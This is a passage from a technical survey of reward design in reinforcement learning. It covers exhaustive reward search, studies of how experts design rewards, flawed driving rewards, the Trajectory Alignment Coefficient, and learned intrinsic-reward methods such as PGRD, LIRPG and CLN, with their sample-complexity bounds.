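### What the search found

For Hungry-Thirsty, Singh and colleagues considered rewards that depend only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty. Such a reward consists of four numbers, which they chose from a set of values between −1 and 1. They tested 3,240 combinations. For each one they tried several learning rates and exploration rates, and kept the best average score. This was the winner:

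| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent did very poorly with the simplest version of the task reward, a positive number for not being hungry and zero otherwise. Singh and colleagues suspect that the agent explored too little because this reward was never negative. Their agent used Q-learning with starting estimates close to zero. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of $-0.05$ at every step forever is worth $-0.05/(1-0.99) = -5$, so a starting estimate of zero is optimistic. When the agent tries an action, the estimate for that action falls, and untried actions look better.

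Many rewards scored higher than the best one that distinguished only between hungry and not hungry. All of these penalised thirst, so negative rewards alone did not produce the best scores. The highest-scoring reward is 0.04 lower per step when the agent is hungry and thirsty than when it is only hungry. A drink lasts about ten steps, so it is worth roughly 0.4, and the agent starts to receive this benefit immediately. Without the thirst penalty, Q-learning must propagate the value of eating back along the whole route from the food before the agent learns that drinking is worthwhile.

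Scores peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only a narrow range around it beat the rewards that ignored thirst. Some other rewards kept the agent free of thirst much more of the time, but they made avoiding thirst so attractive that the agent ate too little.

### Why the search does not scale

Singh and colleagues searched exhaustively because they wanted to show what good rewards look like, and they left efficiency for later. In a second task, the agent had to open boxes to find food, and the search covered 54,000 rewards. Singh and colleagues (2010) averaged scores over 200 environments with lifetimes of at least 10,000 steps, so the search took at least 108 billion steps for a single choice of learning and exploration rates. They chose the candidate values based on their earlier experience with the task.

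The number of possible rewards grows exponentially with the number of values to set. With nine options for each value, there are 6,561 possible rewards for four values and about 43 million for eight. *The pursuit of happiness* (Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, 2022) used a nearly exhaustive search to study rewards based on expectations and comparisons, but only over three weights and an aspiration level. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) instead improves the reward by gradient steps during the agent's life.

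### Thirty experts on the same task

People usually try far fewer rewards. Booth and colleagues recruited 30 participants with reinforcement learning experience from four US research universities, including 17 PhD students and 7 advanced undergraduates. Each had one hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings for Hungry-Thirsty. They had to train at least three agents and think aloud as they worked. They received $40, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. Episodes lasted 200 steps, and a reward again consisted of four numbers. The first 12 participants struggled with the original grid, so the other 18 used a 4-by-4 grid.

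All the available algorithms could learn from the plain task reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise. Even so, 97% of participants shaped the reward. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average.

Booth and colleagues then checked whether each submitted reward encoded the task. They computed a near-optimal policy for each reward and compared its task score with that of the policy for the plain task reward. 83% of the rewards passed with food and water in adjacent corners, but only 47% passed with food and water as far apart as possible. The other 53% failed to encode the task, because even a perfect learner would have learned the wrong behaviour in at least one layout.

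The main cause was a misunderstanding of how agents use rewards. Most participants (83%) gave each state a reward based on how good they thought it was. Being hungry but not thirsty seems better than being both hungry and thirsty, so they gave it a higher reward, often a positive one. But rewards add up over time, so an agent can stay at the water and collect that reward forever. Only 30% of participants mentioned accumulation or how often the agent would visit a state.

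Two of the submitted rewards show the effect. Participant P23 chose −0.05 for hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for only hungry, 0.5 for only thirsty, and 1 for neither. P25 chose −1, 0.3, −0.35 and 1, in the same order. The table gives rough averages per step on the smaller grid, ignoring discounting. The agent either stays at the water and keeps drinking, or walks to the food, eats until it is thirsty and walks back. If it becomes thirsty on the way to the food, it turns around.

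| Reward | Staying at the water | Fetching food 3 steps away | Fetching food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner of the 2009 search | −0.01 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| P23 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| P25 | 0.30 | 0.42 | −0.03 |

All three reward functions favour fetching the food when it is close, but when it is nine steps away, both participants' functions favour staying at the water, where the agent never eats. P23 had remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go". The reward function that won the search avoids this problem because it gives a negative reward for being hungry, whether or not the agent is also thirsty.

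### Rewards that suit only one learner

Booth and colleagues also tested whether participants had overfitted their rewards by tuning them to one learning algorithm at the expense of others. They retrained agents on every reward a participant had tried, using standard versions of the algorithms DDQN, PPO and A2C. They counted a participant's final reward as overfitted if, with at least one algorithm, agents trained on an earlier reward spent at least 20,000 more steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes.

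By this measure, 15 of 22 participants (68%) had overfitted. Participant P20, for example, abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031. The other eight of the 30 participants were left out because they had tried only one reward or submitted one that failed even in the easy layout. The test is fairly easy to fail, since a participant fails if an abandoned reward scored higher than the submitted one with any one of three algorithms. It also ignores the algorithm and settings the participant chose for the reward.

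A larger computer experiment supports the same conclusion. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well Q-learning agents scored with them, then changed one setting and ranked them again. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.07 when they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, and 0.11 when they changed the learning rate from 0.25 to 0.05. In a smaller test with 107 rewards and four algorithms, the highest tau between any two algorithms was 0.25, for PPO and A2C.

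The choice of learner doesn't explain all of this disagreement. A lower discount factor changes which policy is best for a given reward, because distant meals count for less. Each score was an average of only ten runs, so chance also affected the rankings. But some differences were too large for either factor to explain. One reward scored well with DDQN and poorly with A2C, and the gap remained when Booth and colleagues repeated the comparison with 30 new runs.

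### Trial and error in autonomous driving

Like these experts, most practitioners surveyed elsewhere designed rewards by trial and error. In a separate survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 practitioners had used it for their most recent reward. All eight groups of driving researchers who described their process to Knox and colleagues had also used it.

Knox and colleagues also tested the published rewards without training any agents. They compared the return of a car that stays parked with that of a car that drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine rewards they could evaluate gave the crashing car the higher return.

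They then calculated how often a car could crash before it would earn more reward by staying parked. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, it could crash about 2,000 times as often as they estimated a legally drunk US driver aged 16 or 17 would, although one of the nine was for a racing game.

A designer might defend a small collision penalty by arguing that an agent just starting to learn would learn never to move if the penalty were large. Knox and colleagues suggest choosing the true penalty first, then training with a smaller one and raising it to the true value as the agent's driving improves.

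### Giving designers a score

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) quantifies this kind of comparison with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks several examples of behaviour, and Kendall's tau measures how well that ranking agrees with a ranking of the same examples by their returns under the reward.

In Muslimani and colleagues' driving example, a successful trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise crashes has an expected return of $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$, so it ranks above staying parked under this reward. A person would probably prefer to stay parked. The person's ranking and the reward-based ranking agree on five of the six pairs formed by these four options, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$. Muslimani and colleagues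 proved that potential-based shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged if the behaviours in each pair have the same distribution of starting states.

A study with 11 practitioners tested the coefficient on the smaller Hungry-Thirsty grid. Participants repeatedly chose which of two rewards better matched an expert's ranking of 12 examples. When they saw only the rewards and the ranking, they picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time. Seeing the coefficient raised this to 93%, and adding a chart of the rankings raised it to 95%. Reported mental workload, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the coefficient and to 1.83 with both the coefficient and the chart.

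Participants also decided faster on average, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. These times did not include ranking the examples. Muslimani and colleagues had generated the "expert" ranking from the task score, so the study shows that the coefficient helps when the ranking is right. A designer with a less reliable ranking may benefit less.

A study in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* used a harder problem, Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to touch down between two flags. Another 11 practitioners tuned its eight reward weights. Five saw only the returns their weights gave to pairs of example landings, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 20% of attempts when the practitioners had not seen the coefficient and 63% when they had. Workload was about 30%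 lower for the practitioners who saw it.

The groups were very small. The control group's average of 0.20 and standard error of 0.20 imply that one participant's reward worked almost perfectly and the other four almost never worked. Tuning also remained laborious. Participants adjusted the weights an average of 44 times with the coefficient and 50 times without it. The simulator's own reward achieved 100%, and rewards that an algorithm learned from 148 of the expert's preferences averaged 70%. Language models can now draft and test rewards automatically, but most such tools need to train agents between drafts, which would have taken too long for this study.

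### Are searched rewards overfitted too?

An exhaustive search selects a reward only by how well it works for one agent, so it seems especially likely to overfit. Booth and colleagues' results suggest that the 2009 winner's success depended on the test conditions. Their version of Hungry-Thirsty used short episodes and different learning settings, and the best reward for Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.99 was −0.05 when hungry and 0.5 when not, regardless of thirst. Their candidates included a reward very similar to the 2009 winner, with a thirst penalty of 0.05, but it did not perform best.

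This dependence is intended in the optimal reward framework, which defines the optimal reward for a particular agent. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this in the worm task, this time with the worm visible. They varied how many steps ahead the agent could plan and searched for the best reward at each planning depth. An agent that planned eight steps ahead could always find the worm, and no other reward improved on the task reward. An agent that did not plan moved randomly whatever its reward. At depths in between, the reward found by the search helped a great deal, in some cases as much as planning two more steps ahead.

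A reward that fits its agent is useful while the agent stays the same, but it makes comparisons with other algorithms unfair. The framework also allows a reward whose best policy is wrong for the task, provided the agent scores well during its limited lifetime, and longer training can expose this fault. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to specify the task and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. The framework does the same by keeping $F$ separate from $r$.

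### Knowledge, steps, variation and failures

People supplied the task score for the search, chose hunger and thirst as the relevant features, and listed the candidate values. The experts worked with the same features but had to choose the values themselves. The alignment coefficient also requires someone to rank examples of behaviour.

Testing each of the 3,240 rewards for a single lifetime takes 243 million environment steps. The full search used many times more steps because Singh and colleagues repeated it across layouts and learning settings. The experts needed far fewer trials, and the Lunar Lander participants trained no agents while they adjusted their weights.

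Results varied considerably even for a fixed reward and algorithm. The reward that did well with DDQN averaged 232,055 steps without hunger in its first ten runs, but about 139,000 in the 30 repeat runs. Designers who test several draft rewards in a few runs each and pick the best are likely to overestimate its performance in the same way.

Many faults in the hand-written rewards were hard to notice. At least 11 of the 30 submitted rewards encoded the task correctly when food and water were close together but not when they were far apart. A designer who tested only layouts with food and water close together would have had no reason to change the reward. The search avoided this risk by sampling different layouts, but the reward it selected was still specific to the agent and settings that Singh and colleagues had chosen.

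## Learning an intrinsic reward during training on Atari and MuJoCo

The search on Hungry-Thirsty trained a new agent for every candidate reward, so it could handle only rewards with a few values. An algorithm can instead train a single agent and adjust the reward as the agent learns, taking small steps along the gradient of the task score with respect to the reward. Researchers first computed this gradient for agents that plan, and later for policy-gradient agents that play Atari video games or control robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator.

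### Tuning the reward of a planning agent

The 2010 algorithm of Sorg and colleagues is called PGRD, for Policy Gradient for Reward Design. Its agent does not store a policy. At each step, it uses a model of the environment to look $d$ steps ahead and compute a value for each action. If $\eta$ stands for the parameters of the reward and $T(s' \mid s,a)$ for the probability that the model gives to each next state, the value is

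$$Q^d(s,a) = R_\eta(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_b Q^{d-1}(s',b)$$

with $Q^0 = R_\eta$. The agent then picks an action at random, with higher probabilities for actions with higher values.

Planning turns a reward into behaviour by a fixed calculation, so Sorg and colleagues treated $\eta$ as the parameters of the policy. A small change in $\eta$ changes the reward, which changes the planned values and therefore the action probabilities. The derivative of the values follows nearly the same recursion as planning:

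$$\nabla_\eta Q^d(s,a) = \nabla_\eta R_\eta(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \nabla_\eta Q^{d-1}(s',b^*)$$

Here $b^*$ is the best action in $s'$ according to the plan. The rest is ordinary policy-gradient learning. The agent keeps a decaying sum of the directions in $\eta$ that would have made its recent actions more likely. When it receives task reward, it moves $\eta$ along that sum in proportion to the reward.

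Sorg and colleagues tested PGRD on the worm task from the previous section. An agent that plans three steps ahead can't tell which action is best when the worm is four steps away. If it reaches the worm by chance, PGRD raises the rewards for the moves that led there, and the agent can find these closer rewards when it plans later. At every planning depth below six, agents that adapted their reward ate more worms than agents that kept the task reward. At a depth of six, the agent could always find the worm, and adapting the reward didn't help.

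In another experiment, the agent's model left out the walls between the corridors. Learning took more than ten times as long, but agents at all planning depths eventually reached the best possible score. Sorg and colleagues proved that a reward with a separate value for every state and action can compensate for any error in the model. Planning with the wrong model still slowed learning, and the agent that ignored the model learned fastest.

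They also proved that $\eta$ converges, typically to a local optimum of the task score. The proof requires a learning rate that shrinks over time, a small penalty on large parameters and a fixed model. The theorem does not strictly cover the experiments, because they used a constant learning rate and no penalty, and in some of them the agent learned its model during the run.

In 2016, Guo and colleagues extended PGRD to Atari, using the game emulator as the model. But PGRD only works for agents that plan with a model. Most deep reinforcement learning agents have no model, and a reward affects their behaviour only through the learning updates it causes.

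### Differentiating through a learning update

Zheng and colleagues solved this problem with LIRPG (Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient), which builds on the optimal reward framework. LIRPG trains the reward network described in the first section, which gives an intrinsic reward $r_\eta(s,a)$ for each state and action. Each iteration updates the policy weights $\theta$ and then the reward network's weights $\eta$.

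The agent first plays an episode and updates its policy with the combined reward:

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha \sum_t G_t^{\text{total}}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

$$G_t^{\text{total}} = \sum_{i \geq t} \gamma^{i-t} \big(r_i^{\text{task}} + \lambda\, r_\eta(s_i,a_i)\big)$$

This is the standard policy gradient with step size $\alpha$. The new weights $\theta'$ depend on $\eta$, because a different intrinsic reward would have produced a different update. LIRPG therefore applies the chain rule to the task return of the updated policy:

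$$\nabla_\eta J_{\text{task}}(\theta') = \nabla_{\theta'} J_{\text{task}}(\theta') \cdot \nabla_\eta \theta'$$

The second factor describes how the intrinsic reward affects the update. LIRPG treats the old weights $\theta$ as fixed, and the task rewards do not depend on $\eta$, so only the intrinsic part of the return remains:

$$\nabla_\eta \theta' = \alpha\lambda \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \sum_{i \geq t} \gamma^{i-t}\, \nabla_\eta r_\eta(s_i,a_i)$$

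The first factor is the ordinary policy gradient for the task reward, computed at the new weights. If making an action more likely would raise the task return, the product of the two factors raises the intrinsic rewards the agent collects from that action onward, and it lowers them if the task return would fall.

Estimating the first factor properly requires a second episode, played with the new policy, which would double the number of environment steps. Zheng and colleagues instead reuse the first episode and correct for the change of policy by importance sampling:

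$$\nabla_{\theta'} J_{\text{task}} \approx \sum_t G_t^{\text{task}}\, \frac{\nabla_{\theta'} \pi_{\theta'}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

This gives more weight to actions that the new policy chooses more often than the old one did. If an action's probability has risen from 0.5 to 0.5125, its weight is 1.025. The correction is only approximate, because the states and later actions still come from the old policy. It works best when the two policies are close.

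Finally, LIRPG moves $\eta$ along the gradient with its own step size $\beta$, and the next iteration begins.

### A two-action example

A task with a single decision shows how large this gradient is. The agent chooses between actions A and B, and its policy has one weight $\theta$, which gives A a probability of $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At the start $\theta = 0$, so each action has a probability of 0.5. Let $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$. The agent picks A and receives a task reward of 1. The intrinsic reward for A is an adjustable number $\eta$, which starts at 0.

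1. The total return is $1 + 0 = 1$, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{A}) = 1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. The new weight is $\theta' = 0.1 \times 1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$, which raises the probability of A to about 0.5125.
2. Raising $\eta$ by a small amount would have raised $\theta'$ by $0.1 \times 1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$ times that amount.
3. The estimated task gradient at the new weight is $1 \times (0.5125 \times 0.4875)/0.5 \approx 0.50$.
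4. The gradient for the intrinsic reward is the product, $0.05 \times 0.50 \approx 0.025$.

With a step size of $\beta = 0.1$, the intrinsic reward for A rises from 0 to 0.0025. If the agent picks A again, the task reward contributes 400 times as much to the update as the intrinsic reward. The gradient is small because it contains $\alpha$ as a factor. One policy update barely changes the agent's behaviour, so it provides little information about whether the reward was good.

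In the Atari experiments, $\alpha$ started at 0.0007 and $\lambda$ was at most 0.05, so the same calculation would give a gradient below 0.00001. Zheng and colleagues trained the reward network with the optimisers RMSProp and Adam, which divide each gradient by its typical recent size. A small gradient can still produce useful steps as a result, but the division enlarges its noise by the same factor.

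If A had earned no task reward, the estimated task gradient would have been zero and $\eta$ would have stayed the same.

Reusing the episode causes another problem. Suppose that B also gives a reward of 1, so it makes no difference which action the agent picks. With a second episode, the task gradient would average zero, and so would the change in $\eta$. With the reused episode, the gradient is always 0.025 in favour of whichever action the agent picked. A critic that correctly predicts a return of 1 removes this effect, since neither action then does better than expected. Zheng and colleagues gave the reward network its own critic for task returns, but the critic's predictions are poor early in training. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning (2026)*, which uses the same chain rule to tune a coefficient of a policy's update, instead scores the updated policy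 on a separate batch of data.

### Fifteen Atari games

For Atari, Zheng and colleagues added LIRPG to A2C. The reward network had the same structure as the policy network. It received the last four screen images and gave every action an intrinsic reward between −1 and 1. The task reward was the change in game score, which they also limited to this range. They trained each agent for 50 million steps, with five runs per game.

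They compared LIRPG with plain A2C and with A2C plus a constant bonus for every step the agent survived. Relative to human scores, the results were:

| Comparison | Games on which LIRPG did better |
|---|---|
| Plain A2C | 15 of 15, by more than 10% on 9 |
| A2C with a survival bonus | 13 of 15, all except Space Invaders and Asterix |

The survival bonus is a crude piece of human knowledge, but it suits these games because most of them are shooting games, in which an agent that lives longer has more chances to score.

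Zheng and colleagues also checked whether the reward network had only learned a fixed preference for certain actions. They took the networks from one good run of each game and let the agent play for 100,000 steps without further learning. The intrinsic reward for most actions varied considerably, so it depended on the game situation as well as the action.

They chose games on which A2C was known to perform well but did not learn so fast that there was little room for improvement. This is sensible for a first test, but it excludes games on which A2C rarely scores.

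### Simulated robots with delayed rewards

The second set of experiments used PPO to control five simulated robots in MuJoCo: Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. These tasks normally give a reward at every step, mainly for moving forward. Zheng and colleagues made the reward sparser by adding it up and giving the agent the total every 10, 20 or 40 steps. They trained agents for one million steps with ten random seeds.

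When rewards were delayed by 20 steps, LIRPG clearly outperformed PPO on four robots but did worse on Ant. It also beat a survival bonus on four robots and matched it on HalfCheetah, even though Zheng and colleagues picked the best of four bonus sizes for each robot.

They also trained policies on the intrinsic reward alone, while the reward network still learned from the task reward. These agents did about as well as those trained on both rewards on three robots, worse on Hopper, and better on HalfCheetah. A constant survival bonus could not produce these results, because it does not encourage the robot to move forward. The reward network had evidently learned what the task rewarded and could provide that information at every step, without the delay.

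### How strong is the evidence?

The most striking Atari result is less impressive given the unequal tuning described in the first section, which used up to 24 settings for LIRPG but one for plain A2C.

Suppose that the intrinsic reward had no effect and that each of the 24 LIRPG settings received five runs, like the baseline. The 25 average scores for a game would then differ only by chance, and the highest would belong to an LIRPG setting with a probability of 24/25, or 96%. Even with a useless intrinsic reward, LIRPG would therefore beat the baseline on all 15 games with a probability of $0.96^{15} \approx 0.54$. This probability would be lower if the settings had been chosen in separate runs or with fewer settings per game.

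The improvements of more than 10% on nine games are better evidence, although picking the best setting inflates these too. Zheng and colleagues also tuned the survival bonus less than LIRPG. They tried four bonus sizes on two games and used the best one for all 15.

The MuJoCo comparison is fairer than the Atari one because LIRPG used the same settings for all five robots, with $\lambda = 1$ and the task reward multiplied by 0.01. It also included twice as many runs. These results support the claim that a learned reward can help when the task reward arrives late.

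Neither set of experiments shows whether a learned reward is better than one an expert would write. A reviewer of the paper by Zheng and colleagues for the 2018 NeurIPS conference asked for a comparison with another method that uses intrinsic rewards. The published version compares LIRPG only with the survival bonus. For the MuJoCo tasks, an obvious comparison was the original hand-written reward, given at every step. The published curves, for delays of 10, 20 and 40 steps, omit it, so readers cannot tell from them how much of the performance lost to the delay LIRPG recovered.

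Another reviewer pointed out that the paper did not explain why LIRPG worsened performance on Ant. Without an explanation, someone with a new task cannot predict whether LIRPG will help or hurt.

### Looking only one update ahead

LIRPG evaluates a reward by the policy that results from a single update, but a reward influences every update that follows. In the two-action example, suppose the agent picks A and updates its policy ten times while $\eta$ stays at 0. If $\eta$ had been slightly higher from the start, the final weight would have changed by 0.40 times the increase. At the tenth update, the formula treats the weights from previous updates as fixed, so it includes only the effect on that update, which is 0.04 times the increase, and leaves out the other 0.36.

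LIRPG adjusts its intrinsic reward based on the task return after one policy update. This matters most for intrinsic rewards that help only later. In a maze, for example, an agent may know about a small prize near the entrance but not a larger one several rooms away. A reward for entering unexplored rooms would eventually lead the agent to the larger prize, but after one update it would only have drawn the agent away from the small one, lowering the task return. LIRPG would therefore reduce the reward for exploring.

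Differentiating through more updates captures longer-term effects of the intrinsic reward but requires more memory and computation, and noise from each update can accumulate. Cho and Tran's method trains several exploratory policies from a shared starting policy, each for $N$ updates on a different intrinsic reward. It then backpropagates the task gradient through all $N$ updates to improve the starting policy, but does not change the intrinsic rewards. Another option is to train an intrinsic reward over many complete agent lifetimes, so that training accounts for the reward's long-term effects.

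### No guarantee that the best policy survives

The reward network can give any number between −1 and 1 to any state and action, so its rewards do not generally have the potential-based form. With LIRPG, the best policy for the combined reward may therefore not be the best for the task. Zheng and colleagues accept this because they aim to help agents that are too limited to reach the best policy anyway.

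The limits on the intrinsic reward also limit how much it can reduce the task return. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted sum of the weighted intrinsic rewards is at most $\lambda/(1-0.99) = 100\lambda$ in either direction. A policy that is best for the combined reward can therefore fall short of the best task return by at most $200\lambda$. On Atari, this is between 0.6 and 10 points of clipped score, depending on $\lambda$. On MuJoCo, the bound excludes almost nothing, because it is 200 points on a task reward that Zheng and colleagues had already divided by 100, or 20,000 points on the original scale.

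A learned reward can be kept closer to the safe, potential-based form. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2026)* trains a shaping reward for language models and penalises departures from that form. According to the paper's bound, the departure remaining at the end of training could change the ranking of policies by at most 0.001. The penalty also restricts the reward, removing some of the freedom that Zheng and colleagues wanted.

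### The full gradient and a best-response network

In *Learning Intrinsic Rewards as a Bi-Level Optimization Problem*, Zhang, Stadie and Ba (2020) worked out exactly what LIRPG omits. They called their method CLN after Conditional Layer Normalization, the part of the policy network that links the network to the reward. They compared learning a reward to tuning the settings of a supervised learning system, with the intrinsic return as the training score and the task return as the validation score.

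Let $\theta_k$ be the policy weights after $k$ updates. If the policy does not use $\eta$ as an input, the effect of the reward on the next weights is

$$\frac{d\theta_{k+1}}{d\eta} = \big(I + \alpha \nabla^2_\theta J_{\text{total}}\big)\frac{d\theta_k}{d\eta} + \alpha\, \frac{\partial}{\partial \eta}\nabla_\theta J_{\text{total}}$$

The first term carries forward the effects of all earlier updates, and the second is the direct effect on the current update. LIRPG sets $d\theta_k/d\eta$ to zero, leaving only the second term.

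CLN avoids calculating the first term by making the policy depend directly on the reward. Part of the policy network takes weights from the reward network as input and uses them to scale and shift its own activations. During training, CLN adds random noise to these weights, so the policy trains on many slightly different rewards and learns to respond to each. The network then approximates a best-response function, which maps a reward to the policy an agent would learn from it. CLN differentiates this function to get the gradient for $\eta$, without backpropagating through any learning updates.

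Zhang and colleagues tested CLN on the standard MuJoCo tasks with rewards at every step, using five runs each. Its final scores were consistently higher than PPO's and LIRPG's. On several tasks it learned more slowly during the first half of training, probably because the response function was still inaccurate.

Zhang and colleagues also tested LIRPG with the code that Zheng and colleagues had published. It did not improve on PPO's final performance and was sometimes unstable. Zhang and colleagues suggested that LIRPG might work best with sparse rewards. However, they had reservations about the delayed tasks, because a reward every 20 steps is still regular, whereas truly sparse rewards usually arrive only after major progress. They also tried potential-based shaping and found no measurable effect on final performance, but they did not describe the potentials they used.

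One of their experiments, on Hopper, raises a question about why CLN works. The gradient through the policy's direct dependence on $\eta$ worked better alone than combined with the terms that pass through the learning update. When the policy depends directly on $\eta$, changing $\eta$ can improve the agent's behaviour even if the reward does not improve, because $\eta$ then acts partly as extra policy weights trained on the task reward. The experiment does not separate this effect from the benefit of a better reward. Training a new agent on the finished reward, without access to $\eta$, would help to do so.

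### How many samples bilevel methods need

The experiments on LIRPG and CLN do not show how the number of environment steps grows with the required accuracy, but theorists have studied this for bilevel reinforcement learning in general. They usually ask how many samples an algorithm needs until the squared gradient of the outer objective is at most $\varepsilon$ on average. The tilde in $\tilde{O}(\varepsilon^{-3})$ means that logarithmic factors are left out.

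Calculating the exact gradient of the outer objective requires inverting the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the inner objective with respect to the policy weights. The Atari policy network has about 1.7 million weights, so its Hessian would have almost three trillion entries. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) describes some methods that avoid the Hessian but need to visit the same states repeatedly, which is easy in a simulator that can reset to any state but hard on a real robot.

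*On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Singh and colleagues, 2025) proved the first bound for continuous states and actions, $\tilde{O}(\varepsilon^{-3})$. An earlier result for finite tasks was $\tilde{O}(\varepsilon^{-3.5})$. The algorithm trains two policies, one on the current reward and one on the same reward plus a small term, of size $\sigma$, that favors the outer objective. The difference between the two, divided by $\sigma$, replaces the Hessian calculation. The error of this approximation is proportional to $\sigma^2$, but reducing $\sigma$ amplifies sampling noise, which adds an error of about $1/(\sigma^2 n)$ with $n$ samples per outer step. Keeping both errors near $\varepsilon$ requires $\sigma^2 = \varepsilon$ and $n = \varepsilon^{-2}$. The algorithm takes about $\varepsilon^{-1}$ outer steps, so it needs about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ samples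 in total.

*A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning (2026)* reaches the same rate for finite tasks while updating the reward and policy together. Two later results improved the rate to $\tilde{O}(\varepsilon^{-2})$.

*Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) adds a bonus for random behaviour to the inner objective. The best policy then has a known formula, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value. Differentiating this formula requires only long-run sums of the reward's gradient, which a critic can learn the same way it learns ordinary values. The method has no $\sigma$ and therefore no trade-off, so $\varepsilon^{-1}$ samples at each of $\varepsilon^{-1}$ outer steps are enough.

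*Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) keeps the two nearby policies but evaluates both on the same trajectories. Much of the noise is then shared and cancels when the algorithm takes the difference. The algorithm learns the reward, policy and critic together, and the bound includes the samples used to train the critic.

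| Method | Samples | Tasks covered | Main condition on the inner problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two policies, 2025 | $\tilde{O}(\varepsilon^{-3})$ | Continuous states and actions | PL condition on the inner objective combined with the outer one |
| Joint updates, January 2026 | $\tilde{O}(\varepsilon^{-3})$ | Finite states and actions | PL and second-derivative conditions |
| Known formula for the best policy, July 2026 | $\tilde{O}(\varepsilon^{-2})$ | Continuous states and actions | PL condition on the inner objective, and a locally unique solution |
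| Two policies on shared trajectories, November 2026 | $\tilde{O}(\varepsilon^{-2})$ | Continuous states, finite actions | Strong pull toward a reference policy |

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound falls from a million to ten thousand, multiplied by constants that depend on the task. These constants can be very large, so the bounds show how the number of steps grows but can't be used to predict it for a particular game.

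The PL condition in the table, short for Polyak–Łojasiewicz, requires some constant $\mu > 0$ for which

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|\nabla f(\theta)\|^2 \geq \mu\,\big(f(\theta) - f^*\big)$$

where $f$ is the quantity to minimise and $f^*$ its lowest value. In other words, the gradient can be small only when the policy is close to the best one. Sparse rewards violate this in practice. In the chain of states that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, the gradient could be as small as $(1/3)^{H/4}$ for a policy far from the best. For a chain with $H = 40$, $\mu$ would have to be below one billionth, and a bound that depends on $1/\mu$ would be useless.

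Gaur and colleagues (2026) also constructed a case in which the condition fails completely. The policy is smooth, gives every action a positive probability and has values that the critic can represent exactly, yet the gradient is zero at a suboptimal policy. They avoid relying on the condition by adding a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy. With a strong enough penalty, the inner problem has a single solution near the reference, and they prove that training stays in this region with high probability. But their guarantee applies only to the best policy near the reference, which may be far worse than the best policy overall.

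They also assume that a fixed set of features can represent every value function the critic needs. Saxena and colleagues allow for imperfect networks, but their bound then includes approximation errors that do not shrink with more data.

In all of these results, a small gradient means only that slightly changing the reward would bring little improvement. A very different reward might still be much better. *Achieving $\epsilon^{-2}$ Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions (2026)* proves a sample complexity of $\tilde{O}(\epsilon^{-2})$ for ordinary learning with a fixed reward, but it bounds how far the final policy is from the best one, which is a stronger guarantee. The matching exponents therefore do not mean that learning a reward requires no extra samples.

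None of these bounds applies to LIRPG, which takes its gradient after a single update without solving the inner problem. Gaur and colleagues (2026) confirmed the predicted rate in experiments on a small problem built to meet their assumptions. On a simulated walking robot, with five seeds, their method earned higher average returns than an adapted version of the 2025 algorithm.

### Knowledge, steps, variation and failures

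LIRPG needs much less knowledge of the task than a hand-written reward, and its reward network receives the same observations as the policy. PGRD needs more, because its agent must have a model or learn one. In the Acrobot task, where a two-link arm must swing its tip upward, Sorg and colleagues provided a perfect model and 13 reward features, including the height of the tip.

PGRD's worm experiments used 5,000 to 50,000 steps per run, plus a separate search for two learning settings at each planning depth. LIRPG used one million steps per run on MuJoCo and 50 million on Atari, where the search for settings took many times more steps than a single run. LIRPG also trains a reward network and a second critic, which adds computation that counts of environment steps do not include.

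Sorg and colleagues averaged each curve over 36 to 260 runs, while the experiments with LIRPG and CLN used five or ten. LIRPG clearly improved performance on four robots with delayed rewards but reduced it on Ant, and its benefit disappeared when Zhang and colleagues used rewards at every step.

When the learned reward failed, it usually either did not help or made learning unstable. These failures are hard to diagnose because a reward network has no individual terms that a person could inspect and correct.

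## Rewards learned over many earlier runs in grid worlds and Meta-World

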